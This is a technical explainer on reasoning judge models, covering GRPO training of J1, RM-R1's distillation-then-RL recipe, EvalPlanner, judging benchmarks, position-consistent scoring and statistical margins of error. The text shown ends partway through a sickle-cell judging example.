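# Judge models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, compared with reasoning models prompted to review

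## Model judges, reasoning models and how judging is tested

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares the responses of other models. Developers use judges to rank models, to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, and to pick the best of several candidate answers. A reviewer is a judge that checks another model's output inside a live system before anyone acts on it. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) write in *JudgeBench* that judges are appealing because human judgment, long the gold standard, is slow and expensive to collect at scale.

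Suppose a housing charity runs an assistant for tenants. One agent drafts a reply that gives the wrong notice period, and a second model has to catch the mistake before the tenant reads it. For the second model, the charity can use a fairly small one trained specifically to judge, or it can prompt a strong general model to review the reply.

Builders use both prompted reasoning models and judges trained by reinforcement learning. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal work, uses an existing model as its judge, with no further training. Three legal experts graded answers to at least a tenth of the questions in each field of law. The researchers then gave the same answers to Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, and chose Gemini because its scores tracked the experts' most closely. Judges trained for the task include J1, RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM, all from 2025.

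Both kinds of judge now tend to reason before giving a verdict. A reasoning model is one whose developer has trained it to produce many intermediate steps before its final answer. Asked whether 221 is prime, it might try 7, 11 and 13, find that 13 × 17 = 221, and only then answer no, while an ordinary chat model is more likely to answer straight away. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek-R1 are well-known examples. A prompted reasoning judge is a reasoning model given a judging prompt, with no further training by its user. A trained reasoning judge has gone through reinforcement learning on judging tasks. Its developers start from an existing model, the base model, and the fairest test of the training is to compare the judge with that base model under the same prompt.

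### Scores, critiques and comparisons

Many judges output a single number and nothing else. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the usual recipe for such a scalar reward model. Its developers collect pairs of responses in which people or automatic checks have marked one as better, then train the model so that the gap between its two numbers predicts the mark. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model of preference, where r is the number the model gives a response:

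$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If the model scores a corrected draft 3.1 and the faulty one 1.4, its estimated probability that the corrected draft is better is about 85%, but the output includes no explanation.

A generative reward model writes a critique that contains its score or verdict. For the faulty draft, it might write that the notice period contradicts the tenancy agreement quoted in the question, and end with "3 out of 10". In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, the paper on DeepSeek-GRM, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also describe an intermediate type that writes a critique and outputs a separate number. They note that a scalar model returns the same number for the same response on every run, whereas a generative judge can write a different critique each time, so a user can sample several and combine the scores.

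Judges also differ in how many responses they take at once. A pairwise judge gets the question and two drafts and picks the better draft. A pointwise judge scores each draft separately, and the higher score wins. The pairwise judge can compare the drafts directly, but its verdict may depend on which one comes first, which is known as position bias. The pointwise judge avoids this bias because it sees one draft at a time, but it can give both drafts the same score. It also suits a reviewer with only one draft to check, unlike a pairwise judge.

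### How GRPO trains a judge

The developers of J1 and DeepSeek-GRM both used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a model on mathematics problems. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward for an output. GRPO drops that network and instead samples a group of outputs for the same question, using their average reward as the estimate.

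For a judge, one round goes like this. The training set holds a question and two responses, and a label marks response A as the better one. The current judge produces G outputs for this item, each a stretch of reasoning that ends in a verdict. A simple rule gives output i a reward of 1 if its verdict is A and 0 if it is B. The algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the output did better or worse than the rest of its group:

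$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in output i gets this same advantage. The update makes the tokens of above-average outputs more probable and those of below-average outputs less probable. To limit the change, a clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability more than a set fraction from its old value, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

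In a group of 8 verdicts of which 2 are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right verdict has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If 7 of the 8 were right, each right verdict would have an advantage of only +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. If all 8 are right or all 8 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the item, so items that are far too easy or far too hard are wasted.

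The scale of the reward doesn't affect the advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues give +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, while J1's basic reward is 1 or 0, but both become +1.73 and −0.58 when a quarter of the group's verdicts are right. The size of the group does matter. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods, because an output's advantage depends entirely on the other outputs in its group. The original mathematics experiments used 64 samples per prompt.

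The reward depends only on the verdict. In the example, careless reasoning that happens to reach A gets +1.73, while careful reasoning that reaches the wrong verdict through a mistake in the last step gets −0.58. A blind guess between two verdicts is right half the time, so the reward for any one output is a noisy signal of how good its reasoning was. The method assumes that, over thousands of items, good reasoning comes before correct verdicts often enough for the training to favour it.

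### The benchmarks

A judging benchmark is a set of questions, each with two or more responses and a label marking the best one. A judge's accuracy is the share of questions on which its choice matches the label. Benchmarks differ mostly in where the label comes from. It can come from checking which response is correct if the task is verifiable, such as a sum or a program with unit tests, while on a preference task it reflects which response somebody liked better.

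*RewardBench* (2024) describes the earliest of these benchmarks, a collection of prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected response. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) count 2,985 prompts from a mixture of sources: pairs from earlier chat benchmarks with hand-checked labels, correct code against buggy code, trick pairs in which the worse answer looks good, and requests that a model should or should not refuse. The reasoning pairs have become less useful as a test. Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that the strongest model reached 97% on the mathematics and coding pairs, and they suspect contamination, since developers widely use one of the source datasets to train reward models.

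RM-Bench tests whether a judge can pick the right answer regardless of how it is presented. Each of its roughly 1,330 prompts comes with three right and three wrong responses. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), which uses the benchmark, the three versions are a concise one, a detailed one in plain text and a detailed one with formatting. Each right response is compared with each wrong one, giving nine pairs per prompt. In the hard pairs, the wrong answer is more elaborate than the right one. *RM-Bench* (2024) evaluated nearly 40 reward models and reported that even the best struggled to beat chance on these pairs.

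*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 49 real-world scenarios in two formats, choosing between a pair of responses and choosing the best of several. Malik and colleagues class it among the benchmarks that measure agreement with human or model preferences rather than correctness.

JudgeBench is small, hard and widely quoted. Tan and colleagues took difficult questions with checkable answers from college-level exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept those it got right only some of the time, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because one model wrote both answers, they look alike, and style gives a judge little help. The process produced 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

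A known side effect of this method is that the pairs are hardest to judge for the model that wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly, but only 44.8% of a further 270 pairs that the same researchers built from its own answers. The J1 paper uses the 350 GPT-4o pairs, which puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage as a judge.

Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) in two parts. The Preference part holds 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where a user types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for one or for a tie. Accuracy is calculated without the ties, which presumably explains why *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts 10,200 pairs. Each label is one person's vote, so even a judge that knew average taste perfectly would score well below 100%.

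The Correctness part of PPE starts from five standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Four models each answered the questions 32 times, and an automatic check marked every answer. Frick and colleagues removed most questions that a model almost always got right or almost always got wrong. From each of the remaining 2,555 questions, they drew five pairs of one right and one wrong answer, about 12,700 pairs in total.

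FollowBenchEval, the smallest with 205 pairs, tests whether a judge can check several constraints at once. Whitehouse and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise a dialogue in one sentence of fewer than 15 words that includes the word "stuff".

### What has come since

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 because leading models had little room left to improve on the original. The models they tested scored about 20 points lower on the new version. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users. Except in one special category, each item has four responses, one of them correct, so random guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% when choosing between two responses.

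The labels come from a different source in each of its six domains:

- Factuality (475 prompts): two language models check each answer separately, and it gets a label only if they agree.
- Focus (495): the wrong answers respond to a slightly altered question, and nobody checks each item.
- Safety (450): rubrics and human annotators decide whether a model should have complied.
- Mathematics (183): a majority vote proposes the right answer, and a person verifies every item.
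- Precise instruction following (160): a small program tests a constraint such as "answer without the letter u".
- Ties (102): the question has several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A judge should rank all of them above the wrong ones without strongly preferring one to another.

The factuality labels came from two model judges, so a judge that tends to make the same mistakes will look better than it is. The researchers spot-checked the labels, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also ran each prompted model in two ways, choosing among the four responses and rating each one alone, and reported the better result, which slightly favours the prompted models.

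RewardBench 2 has mostly supplemented the older tests. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports results on both RewardBench and RewardBench 2. It drops RewardBench 2's Ties domain, leaving 1,763 items, because its judges must name a single best response. *AdaJudge* (January 2026) still relies on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. In specialised fields such as law, some teams skip public benchmarks and measure the judges' agreement with their own experts, as in the PLawBench pilot.

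### One order or both

A judge that tends to pick whichever response comes first can look competent if it sees each pair in only one order. Position-consistent accuracy corrects for this by showing the judge each pair twice, once in each order, and giving credit only if it picks the right response both times.

Whitehouse and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to judge the 350 JudgeBench pairs with the answers in both orders. It was right on 67.4% of the pairs in one order and 42.3% in the other, but only 32.3% in both. By subtraction, it was right in only one order on 45.1% of the pairs and wrong in both on 22.6%. The 32.3% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing each verdict at random, though the average over the two orders, about 55%, makes the model look like a weak but working judge.

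Random guessing would score 25% under JudgeBench's two-order scoring, so GPT-4o with a bare prompt did better than chance in the original results, at 50.86%. Tan and colleagues describe it as no better than random guessing, and several older fine-tuned judges as well below that, but 50% is the chance level for a single verdict. PandaLM, an early fine-tuned judge, scored 13.14%, which is below chance and suggests a strong bias towards one position or many ties.

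Scores for the same model can also differ between papers. Tan and colleagues report 40.86% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these pairs, while the J1 paper reports 32.3%. Tan and colleagues prompt the model to write its own answer before judging, and they count a pair as correct even if the model gives the right verdict in one order and a tie in the other. These two choices probably explain most of the gap, and they make it unsafe to compare scores between the two papers.

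The J1 paper counts a pair as correct on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval only if the judge is right in both orders, but on PPE, RewardBench and RM-Bench it tests each pair in one random order. A score of 60 on JudgeBench is therefore a much better result than a 60 on PPE.

### How much of a gap is luck

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its builders might have collected, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. For accuracy p on n independent items, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% accuracy, the margin is 4.8 points either way on JudgeBench's 350 pairs and 6.3 points on FollowBenchEval's 205. At 50% accuracy, the margins are 5.2 and 6.8 points.

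| Benchmark | Items | Score from guessing | 95% margin at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBenchEval | 205 pairs, both orders | 25% | ±6.3 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs, both orders | 25% | ±4.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, mostly four responses each | 25% (Ties aside) | ±2.5 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | 50% | ±1.6 |
| RM-Bench | about 4,000 pairs, as the J1 paper counts them | 50% | ±1.4 |
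| PPE Preference | about 10,200 pairs | 50% | ±0.9 |
| PPE Correctness | about 12,700 pairs | 50% | ±0.8 |

The margins for the large benchmarks are too narrow because many of their pairs share a prompt. PPE Correctness has five pairs for each of its 2,555 prompts. If a judge always got all five right or all five wrong, the true margin would be closer to 1.8 points. RewardBench 2 has a wider margin than its size suggests because its final score weights all six domains equally, so the 102 items in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus. Scores for a single category have even wider margins, such as about 14 points on JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs.

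Two judges tested on the same pairs share some of the luck in which pairs were chosen, so whether chance could explain the gap between their scores depends on how many pairs only one of them got right. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 80.86% on JudgeBench at its high reasoning setting and 76.57% at medium, a difference of 15 pairs. That is slightly more than chance would usually produce if the two settings gave different results on 45 pairs, but within the usual range if they differed on 75.

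## The case for training by reinforcement learning alone: J1

GRPO can reward a judge only if there is a way to determine which verdict is right. Mathematics problems have answer keys, but there is no key for a request such as "draft a reply to my landlord". Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta, who developed J1, deliberately produce the worse of two responses, so every judging task has a checkable answer, even when the subject is an essay or a piece of advice. They argue that a developer can then train a judge much as DeepSeek trained R1 on problems with known answers, by rewarding right verdicts so that the reasoning that leads to them becomes more common. Nobody labels the pairs by hand, and the judge never copies a stronger model's reasoning about them.

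The 2025 versions of the paper covered judges built on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The version that Whitehouse and colleagues published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations adds judges built on Qwen3-32B, an open Alibaba model that already reasons before it answers. One of the Qwen judges outscored o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on three of the paper's five benchmarks.

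### Where the bad answers come from

J1 learns from about 22,000 pairs, which Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, had put together for an earlier judge called EvalPlanner. The two teams share four members. About 17,000 of the pairs start from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the J1 paper puts the rest, from the mathematics dataset MATH, at 5,000. (The EvalPlanner paper's exact counts are 17,588 and 4,141.)

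For a WildChat pair, a language model rewrites the user's instruction into a closely related one with a different meaning, then writes a good answer to the rewritten instruction. That answer serves as the bad answer to the original instruction. In one training example, the user asks whether a table can be to the right of a bag and to the left of a box while the bag is to the right of the box, which is impossible. The rewritten question puts the box to the left of the table and the bag to the left of the box, which is possible, so the bad answer reasons correctly about the rewritten question but reaches the wrong conclusion for the user's.

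However, a judge can spot the bad answer without solving this puzzle. The answer begins by listing the three statements, and two of them aren't the user's. A judge that compares the list with the question will get the verdict right.

The judge can't use that shortcut on the MATH pairs. Saha and colleagues had Mixtral, an open model, attempt each problem several times, then paired a solution that reached the right final answer with one that didn't. Both solutions address the same problem, so the judge has to find the mistake or work out the answer.

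Whitehouse and colleagues present J1's small training set of 22,000 pairs as a strength. DeepSeek-GRM-27B was trained on 237,000 pairs and scored 62.2% on PPE overall, against 69.6% for J1's 70B judge. But J1's 70B judge is also the larger model. J1's 8B judge, trained on the same 22,000 pairs, scored 59.8%, below DeepSeek-GRM-27B.

### One pair under each reward

Each pair appears twice in the same training batch, once in each order. The judge writes five outputs per copy, which is a small group for GRPO. If the judge is right 90% of the time on an item, all five outputs agree in 59% of groups, and it learns nothing from those groups. At 60% accuracy, all five agree in only 9% of groups. With groups this small, most of the learning comes from pairs that the judge finds difficult.

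Suppose the puzzle is given to a judge that leans towards whichever answer it reads first. In the first copy, the correct answer is A, and the judge's five verdicts are A, A, A, A, B. In the second copy, the correct answer is B, and the verdicts are B, A, A, A, A.

Under J1's basic reward of 1 or 0, the first copy has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so each A gets an advantage of +0.5 and each B gets −2.0. In the second copy, each B gets +2.0 and each A gets −0.5. Across both copies, the advantages for A sum to zero, as do those for B, so training doesn't reward favouring a position. With the first copy alone, each A would have had an advantage of +0.5, and training would have strengthened the judge's bias.

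The second, stricter reward is 1 only if the judge is correct in both orders. Suppose each output in the first copy is matched with one in the second. The first match (A, then B) is right both times and gets 1. The next three (A, then A) are right once and get 0, as does the last, which is wrong twice. The first output in each copy now has an advantage of +2.0, and every other output has −0.5. Three correct verdicts in the first copy have gone from +0.5 to −0.5 because the judge was wrong when the answers were swapped. This reward is also noisier, since a well-reasoned output gets no credit if the output matched with it is wrong by chance.

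J1's developers also trained judges that give scores:

- A pairwise judge with scores reads both answers and gives each a number from 0 to 10. Scores of 8.5 for the correct answer and 4 for the other earn 1, while 6 and 7 earn 0.
- A pairwise judge with scores and a verdict writes all three, but only the verdict counts towards the reward. It could score the correct answer lower, still name it the winner and earn 1.
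- A pointwise judge might give the correct answer 7.5 in one output and the wrong answer 6 in another. The order of the scores matches the label, so both outputs earn 1. If it gave the wrong answer 8, both would earn 0, including the output with the sensible 7.5.

The pointwise version is useful because labels saying which of two answers is better are much easier to get than reliable scores for single answers. But the reward depends only on the order of the two scores, so scores of 2.1 and 2.0 earn the same reward as scores of 9 and 1. The reward doesn't train the judge to give a 7 any particular meaning, or to make a 7 on one question match a 7 on another. In practice, the scores cluster between 8 and 10.

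The multitask judge learns the pairwise scoring task and the pointwise task together. The conference poster by Whitehouse and colleagues compares it with judges that learned only one of the two, all starting from Qwen3-32B, on PPE Correctness:

| Judge | Correct in one order | Correct in both orders (pairwise) or without a tie (pointwise) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise only | 74.6% | 65.2% |
| Pointwise only | – | 69.3% |
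| Multitask, used pairwise | 76.8% | 67.0% |
| Multitask, used pointwise | – | 70.6% |

Training on both tasks improved results on each by 1 to 2 points. The team conclude that pointwise judging does better on the strict measure and pairwise judging does better when each pair appears in a single order. The second conclusion depends on how ties are counted. The pointwise-only judge gave equal scores on 13.0% of pairs, and breaking those ties at random would raise its result to about 75.8%, slightly above the pairwise-only judge. Doing the same with the multitask judge's pointwise scores gives about 75.9%, a point below its pairwise result.

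### Which choices mattered

The developers changed one part of the training recipe at a time, mostly on the 8B judge. The JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval columns use the stricter two-order scoring.

| Version of the 8B judge | PPE | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default: 1 if correct, 0 if not | 59.8 | 85.7 | 42.0 | 73.4 | 48.3 |
| Negative reward for a wrong verdict | 59.6 | 85.4 | 44.9 | 70.8 | 42.0 |
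| Extra reward for correct format | 59.3 | 85.6 | 40.3 | 71.8 | 49.3 |
| Prompt asking for a plan first | 59.0 | 85.8 | 44.3 | 71.8 | 50.2 |
| Scores instead of a verdict | 60.2 | 85.8 | 41.7 | 72.3 | 46.3 |
| Scores and a verdict | 59.5 | 85.1 | 41.4 | 71.5 | 41.0 |
| No penalty for drifting from the reference model | 59.6 | 84.9 | 42.9 | 69.8 | 48.3 |
| Bonus for more varied output | 59.1 | 84.1 | 39.4 | 71.7 | 42.4 |

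Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the simplest reward works best and that penalties and format rewards do slight harm. But the result for the negative reward suggests that the table may not be precise enough to show such small differences. GRPO ignores the scale of the reward, so rewards of 1 and −1 should train the judge just as 1 and 0 do. Unless many outputs lacked a readable verdict and earned some third value, the first two rows report two runs of the same training setup. Yet they differ by 6.3 points on FollowBenchEval and 2.6 on RM-Bench. If that is the ordinary variation between runs, most of the other differences in the table are too small to mean anything. The team did measure the variation from sampling the judge's output. The 70B judge's score on PPE Correctness varied by only about 0.1 points across eight seeds, but those seeds repeated only the judging and so don't measure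 variation between training runs.

The bonus for varied output seems to have hurt the judge, which scored lower on all five benchmarks and wrote longer, more repetitive text with it. The penalty for drifting from the reference model mattered less, and the developers removed it for the 70B judge to encourage exploration.

Rewarding consistency had a clearer effect. On PPE Correctness, the untrained 8B model was right in both orders on 30.2% of pairs. Training on one random order raised this to 38.3%, training on both orders to 39.1%, and adding the stricter reward to 43.9%. The last gain is far outside the margin of error for 12,700 pairs. Accuracy in a single order barely changed, from 59.2% to 58.4%, so the judge became more consistent without getting better at distinguishing good answers from bad. The headline 8B judge apparently doesn't use the stricter reward. Its JudgeBench score of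 42.0% matches the version trained on both orders with the plain reward, while the version with the stricter reward scored 45.4%.

To test whether the written reasoning helps, the team trained a scalar reward model, which outputs only a number, from the same 8B model on the same data. It scored 57.5% on PPE against J1's 59.8%, and 82.6% on RewardBench against 85.7%. J1's largest lead, 58.5% against 51.1%, appears under RM-Bench in the paper but almost certainly belongs to JudgeBench, because the neighbouring column holds J1's usual RM-Bench score of 73.4%. On RM-Bench, the scalar model was slightly ahead, at 74.0%. Reasoning seems to have helped most on difficult questions with a checkable answer, where a judge can work the answer out for itself.

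### What the reasoning looks like

The length of the reasoning changes a good deal early in training, then settles at around 500 tokens for most pairwise judges and 300 to 400 for the pointwise judge, which has no second answer to compare.

In one published example, the problem is to find the sum of the sums of all two-element subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. The judge first solves it independently, reasoning that each number appears in five of the 15 subsets, so the total is 5 × 21 = 105. It then checks that the first answer reaches 105 and finds the faulty addition in the second. In another example, about the area of a right triangle, it follows a wrong solution line by line until it finds the step that incorrectly simplifies a product of square roots.

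Whitehouse and colleagues report that J1 learns to set out criteria, write a reference answer, reconsider its first impression, and explain what is wrong with the weaker response. Training alone doesn't explain all of these habits, because the prompt printed in the paper includes instructions to give criteria, a detailed comparison and, where useful, a reference answer. It has no instruction to reconsider or give feedback, so those two habits are better evidence that training changed how the model judges.

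### The same data without online learning

EvalPlanner makes the best comparison for J1, since it has the same training pairs and the same base models but a different training method. Its reasoning has a fixed structure. The judge reads the instruction and writes a plan for evaluating answers to it, then applies the plan to the two responses, then gives a verdict. With x for the instruction, a and b for the responses, z for the plan, e for the execution and y for the verdict, Saha and colleagues write:

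$$p(y \mid x,a,b) = \sum_{z}\sum_{e} p(y \mid e,z,x,a,b)\; p(e \mid z,x,a,b)\; p(z \mid x)$$

The last term contains only x, so the plan can't be tailored to one of the responses. For a question asking for two attributes of a restaurant, for example, the plan might be to check that a response gives both, that their values match the text and that it adds nothing else.

For each instruction, the model writes 5 plans and carries out each one 8 times, 4 times per order, which makes 40 attempts. Attempts that reach the right verdict are good examples, and the rest are bad ones. The developers first fine-tune the model on good examples. They then apply Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of texts written in advance to make the model more likely to write the good text in each pair and less likely to write the bad one. After a first round of DPO on 5,000 pairs, the improved model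 writes new attempts for the remaining 17,000, and the developers use those in a second round.

DPO is an offline method because the model learns from a fixed set of text. GRPO, which J1 uses, is online. The judge writes new outputs for every batch, so it always learns from its current mistakes. EvalPlanner's results suggest that this matters. A single round of DPO on all 22,000 pairs scored 92.5% on RewardBench, barely above the 92.3% from 5,000 pairs. Splitting the data into two rounds, with new outputs generated in between, scored 93.9%.

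| Benchmark | EvalPlanner 8B | J1 8B | EvalPlanner 70B | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 52.8 | 59.2 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| PPE Preference | 55.5 | 60.3 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
| RewardBench | 83.0 | 85.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 68.1 | 73.4 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 30.2 | 42.0 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 45.3 | 48.3 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

At 70B, only J1's gain on PPE Correctness is clearly larger than chance would explain. It is largest on the MATH questions (81.7% to 86.0%) and the coding questions (62.2% to 66.0%). J1's leads on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval are about 12 and 8 pairs. It trails on RewardBench by half a point, or about 15 pairs, even though its developers used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each model to keep. This gave J1 an advantage on that benchmark, because Saha and colleagues chose their versions using 300 held-out training pairs.

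The scores in the RM-Bench row may not be comparable. Saha and colleagues say that their RM-Bench scores, including 82.1% for EvalPlanner, require a correct verdict in both orders. The J1 paper lists the same figure for EvalPlanner but describes its own scores as coming from a single order. If both descriptions are right, EvalPlanner was ahead on this benchmark.

The gaps at 8B are much wider, but EvalPlanner is unusually weak at that size. It scored below its untrained base model on PPE Correctness (52.8% against 54.7%) and on JudgeBench (30.2% against 32.3%). Saha and colleagues designed and tested their recipe at 70B, and it may not suit a smaller model, whose first attempts contain fewer good examples to learn from. The structure of the reasoning isn't the cause, because when J1's developers used GRPO with a prompt in EvalPlanner's style, the 8B judge scored 44.3% on JudgeBench, about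 the same as with their usual prompt.

The evidence for online learning is good for 8B models, modest for 70B models, and strongest on checkable tasks. A developer with a large model and a working DPO setup would gain only a few points by switching to online learning.

### Does J1 only learn to spot the wrong question?

More than three-quarters of the training pairs contain an answer to a distorted instruction, and a judge could learn to spot those answers just by checking whether they match the request. In practice, bad answers usually address the right question but answer it incorrectly.

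EvalPlanner tests one of the two kinds of pair on its own. Saha and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B on 2,500 MATH problems and no WildChat prompts, and its RewardBench score rose from 84.0% to 90.5%, about two-thirds of the gain from the full recipe. Fine-tuning the model to give a verdict without reasoning raised the score only to 86.2%, and fine-tuning it on good reasoning alone raised it to 86.8%, so most of the improvement came from contrasting good reasoning with bad. Distorted instructions can't explain any of this gain, but the experiment used DPO, and nobody has published the same test for J1.

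J1's transfer results support the same conclusion. On PPE Correctness, where both answers address the question, the 70B judge improved on its base model in all five subjects, by 12.9 points in mathematics and by 4.7 to 6.9 in the others. The pairwise judge built on Qwen3-32B gained most on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where it rose 11.6 points, which suggests that training on the MATH pairs did not mainly improve judgments about mathematics.

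The objection is stronger for human preference. On the Chatbot Arena votes in PPE Preference, J1's 70B judge scored 66.3% and its base model 65.9%, a difference well inside the margin of error. The 17,000 WildChat pairs should have helped most here, since they come from the same sort of everyday request. The 70B judge's biggest gain, 17.1 points, came on FollowBenchEval. Checking an answer against a list of constraints is close to the skill that distorted instructions train. That skill is useful to a reviewer but doesn't help much in predicting which of two acceptable answers a person will prefer. Single votes are also noisy, so even a much better judge would have had limited room to improve.

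### Doing without a teacher

The J1 paper also compares J1 with models that learned to reason by imitation, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the same Llama models on 800,000 long pieces of reasoning written by R1. At 70B, the imitation model scored 46.0% on JudgeBench against J1's 60.0%, and 86.9% on RewardBench against 93.3%. On PPE Correctness, the gap was under 2 points. But R1's reasoning was about problems in general, and a model trained to imitate a strong judge's reasoning about which answer is better might score much higher.

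Xu et al. (2026) tested this more directly in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, training 8B judges that can use tools while they reason. A version trained entirely by reinforcement learning performed as well as versions that began with distillation. This result may depend on the tools, which let the judges check their work and which J1 did not have.

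Unlike J1, the model in *Think-J* (Huang, He and Zhou, 2026) first learns from a small set of curated judgments and then trains by reinforcement learning, either offline or online. The offline version needs a separate critic model to build its good and bad examples, whereas the online version needs only a rule for the reward, as J1 does.

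## The case for copying a stronger model's reasoning first: RM-R1

GRPO can only strengthen reasoning that the judge already sometimes produces. A small model that never considers whether a medical answer is accurate is unlikely to start just because its correct verdicts earn a reward. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *RM-R1* that this is the weakness of training by reinforcement learning alone, because weaker models often fail to find good criteria for open-ended questions by trial and error. Their judge therefore first learns to copy judgements written by a stronger model, and then trains with reinforcement learning.

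The judges start from Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a family of open chat models from Alibaba, in versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues presented the work at the same 2026 conference as J1. J1's developers see training without a teacher model as an advantage, while the RM-R1 paper calls reinforcement learning alone "insufficient".

### Claude judges, o3 corrects

The training set has about 72,000 labelled pairs covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. Around 54,000 come from a public collection by the company Skywork, from which Chen and colleagues first discarded roughly 30% of the pairs. In the discarded pairs, every rejected response contained a leftover marker that opens a chat turn and no accepted response did, so a judge could have got them all right by looking for the marker.

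The team set aside about 12% of the pairs, some 8,700, for distillation. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet received each pair with the judging prompt and wrote a trace, which consists of its reasoning and a verdict. About a quarter of its verdicts were wrong, mostly on the harder chat questions. For those, OpenAI's o3 received the prompt, the faulty trace and the correct answer, and wrote a new trace ending in that answer. Chen and colleagues chose this order because Claude did well on easier tasks and paid attention to safety, while o3 was better on hard tasks but tended to put helpfulness ahead of safety.

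So o3 was given the conclusion before it wrote roughly 2,200 of the traces. On a mathematics problem this does little harm, since a correct answer usually has a sound argument behind it. On a chat question the label may reflect only somebody's taste, and o3 still had to justify it. *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* (2025), which describes a search-relevance judge for the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu, instead keeps a teacher's trace only if its final label matches the true one. This avoids invented justifications, but it also removes the items that were difficult for the teacher.

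### Copying, then practice

Distillation here is ordinary fine-tuning. With x for the question and its two responses, and y for the teacher's trace, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log r_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which makes each token of the trace more probable, given the tokens before it. After one pass through the traces, the judge trains with GRPO on the remaining 64,000 or so pairs. It writes seven outputs per pair, and each earns +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

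Adding a reward for correct formatting made no significant difference, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the distilled judge having already learned the format. That can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues' Think-J judges also learn from a teacher's traces first, yet removing their penalty for bad formatting cut the 32B judge's RewardBench score from 90.5% to 79.4%.

Why continue with reinforcement learning if the teacher's traces are good? The RM-R1 paper's answer is that a judge that only imitates may settle for a shortcut, such as preferring the longer response, and it includes a short proof. Suppose a developer keeps a share α of the examples, those of high quality, for imitation. The shortcut gives the wrong verdict on a share ε of the examples kept and on a larger share p of those thrown away. Across all examples it fails at the rate

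$$\delta = \alpha\varepsilon + (1-\alpha)p$$

If α is 75%, ε is 2% and p is 30%, then δ is 9%. Giving up the shortcut improves the judge's imitation score by only 2 points, but it improves the reward in reinforcement learning by 9, because reinforcement learning also includes the examples that the filter removed. The proof assumes that shortcuts fail more often on the discarded examples, which is plausible. However, RM-R1 didn't discard the pairs that Claude got wrong, so the proof doesn't quite fit its recipe and fits the Xiaohongshu recipe better.

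### The chain of rubrics

Chen and colleagues also give the judge a set procedure called a chain of rubrics. The judge first sorts the task as reasoning or chat. Reasoning covers mathematics, code and anything that needs several steps of inference, while chat covers conversation, rewriting, safety and general requests for help. For a reasoning task, the judge solves the problem itself, then compares both responses with its own solution. For a chat task, it writes criteria for the question, gives each a percentage weight, justifies the weights and evaluates both responses against the criteria. In either case, it quotes or summarises the responses as evidence before it gives a verdict.

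One published example uses the question "symptoms of sickle-cell disease". Response A only lists 11 symptoms. Response B, which is labelled as the better one, briefly explains the disease, describes seven symptoms in about a sentence each and suggests seeing a doctor.

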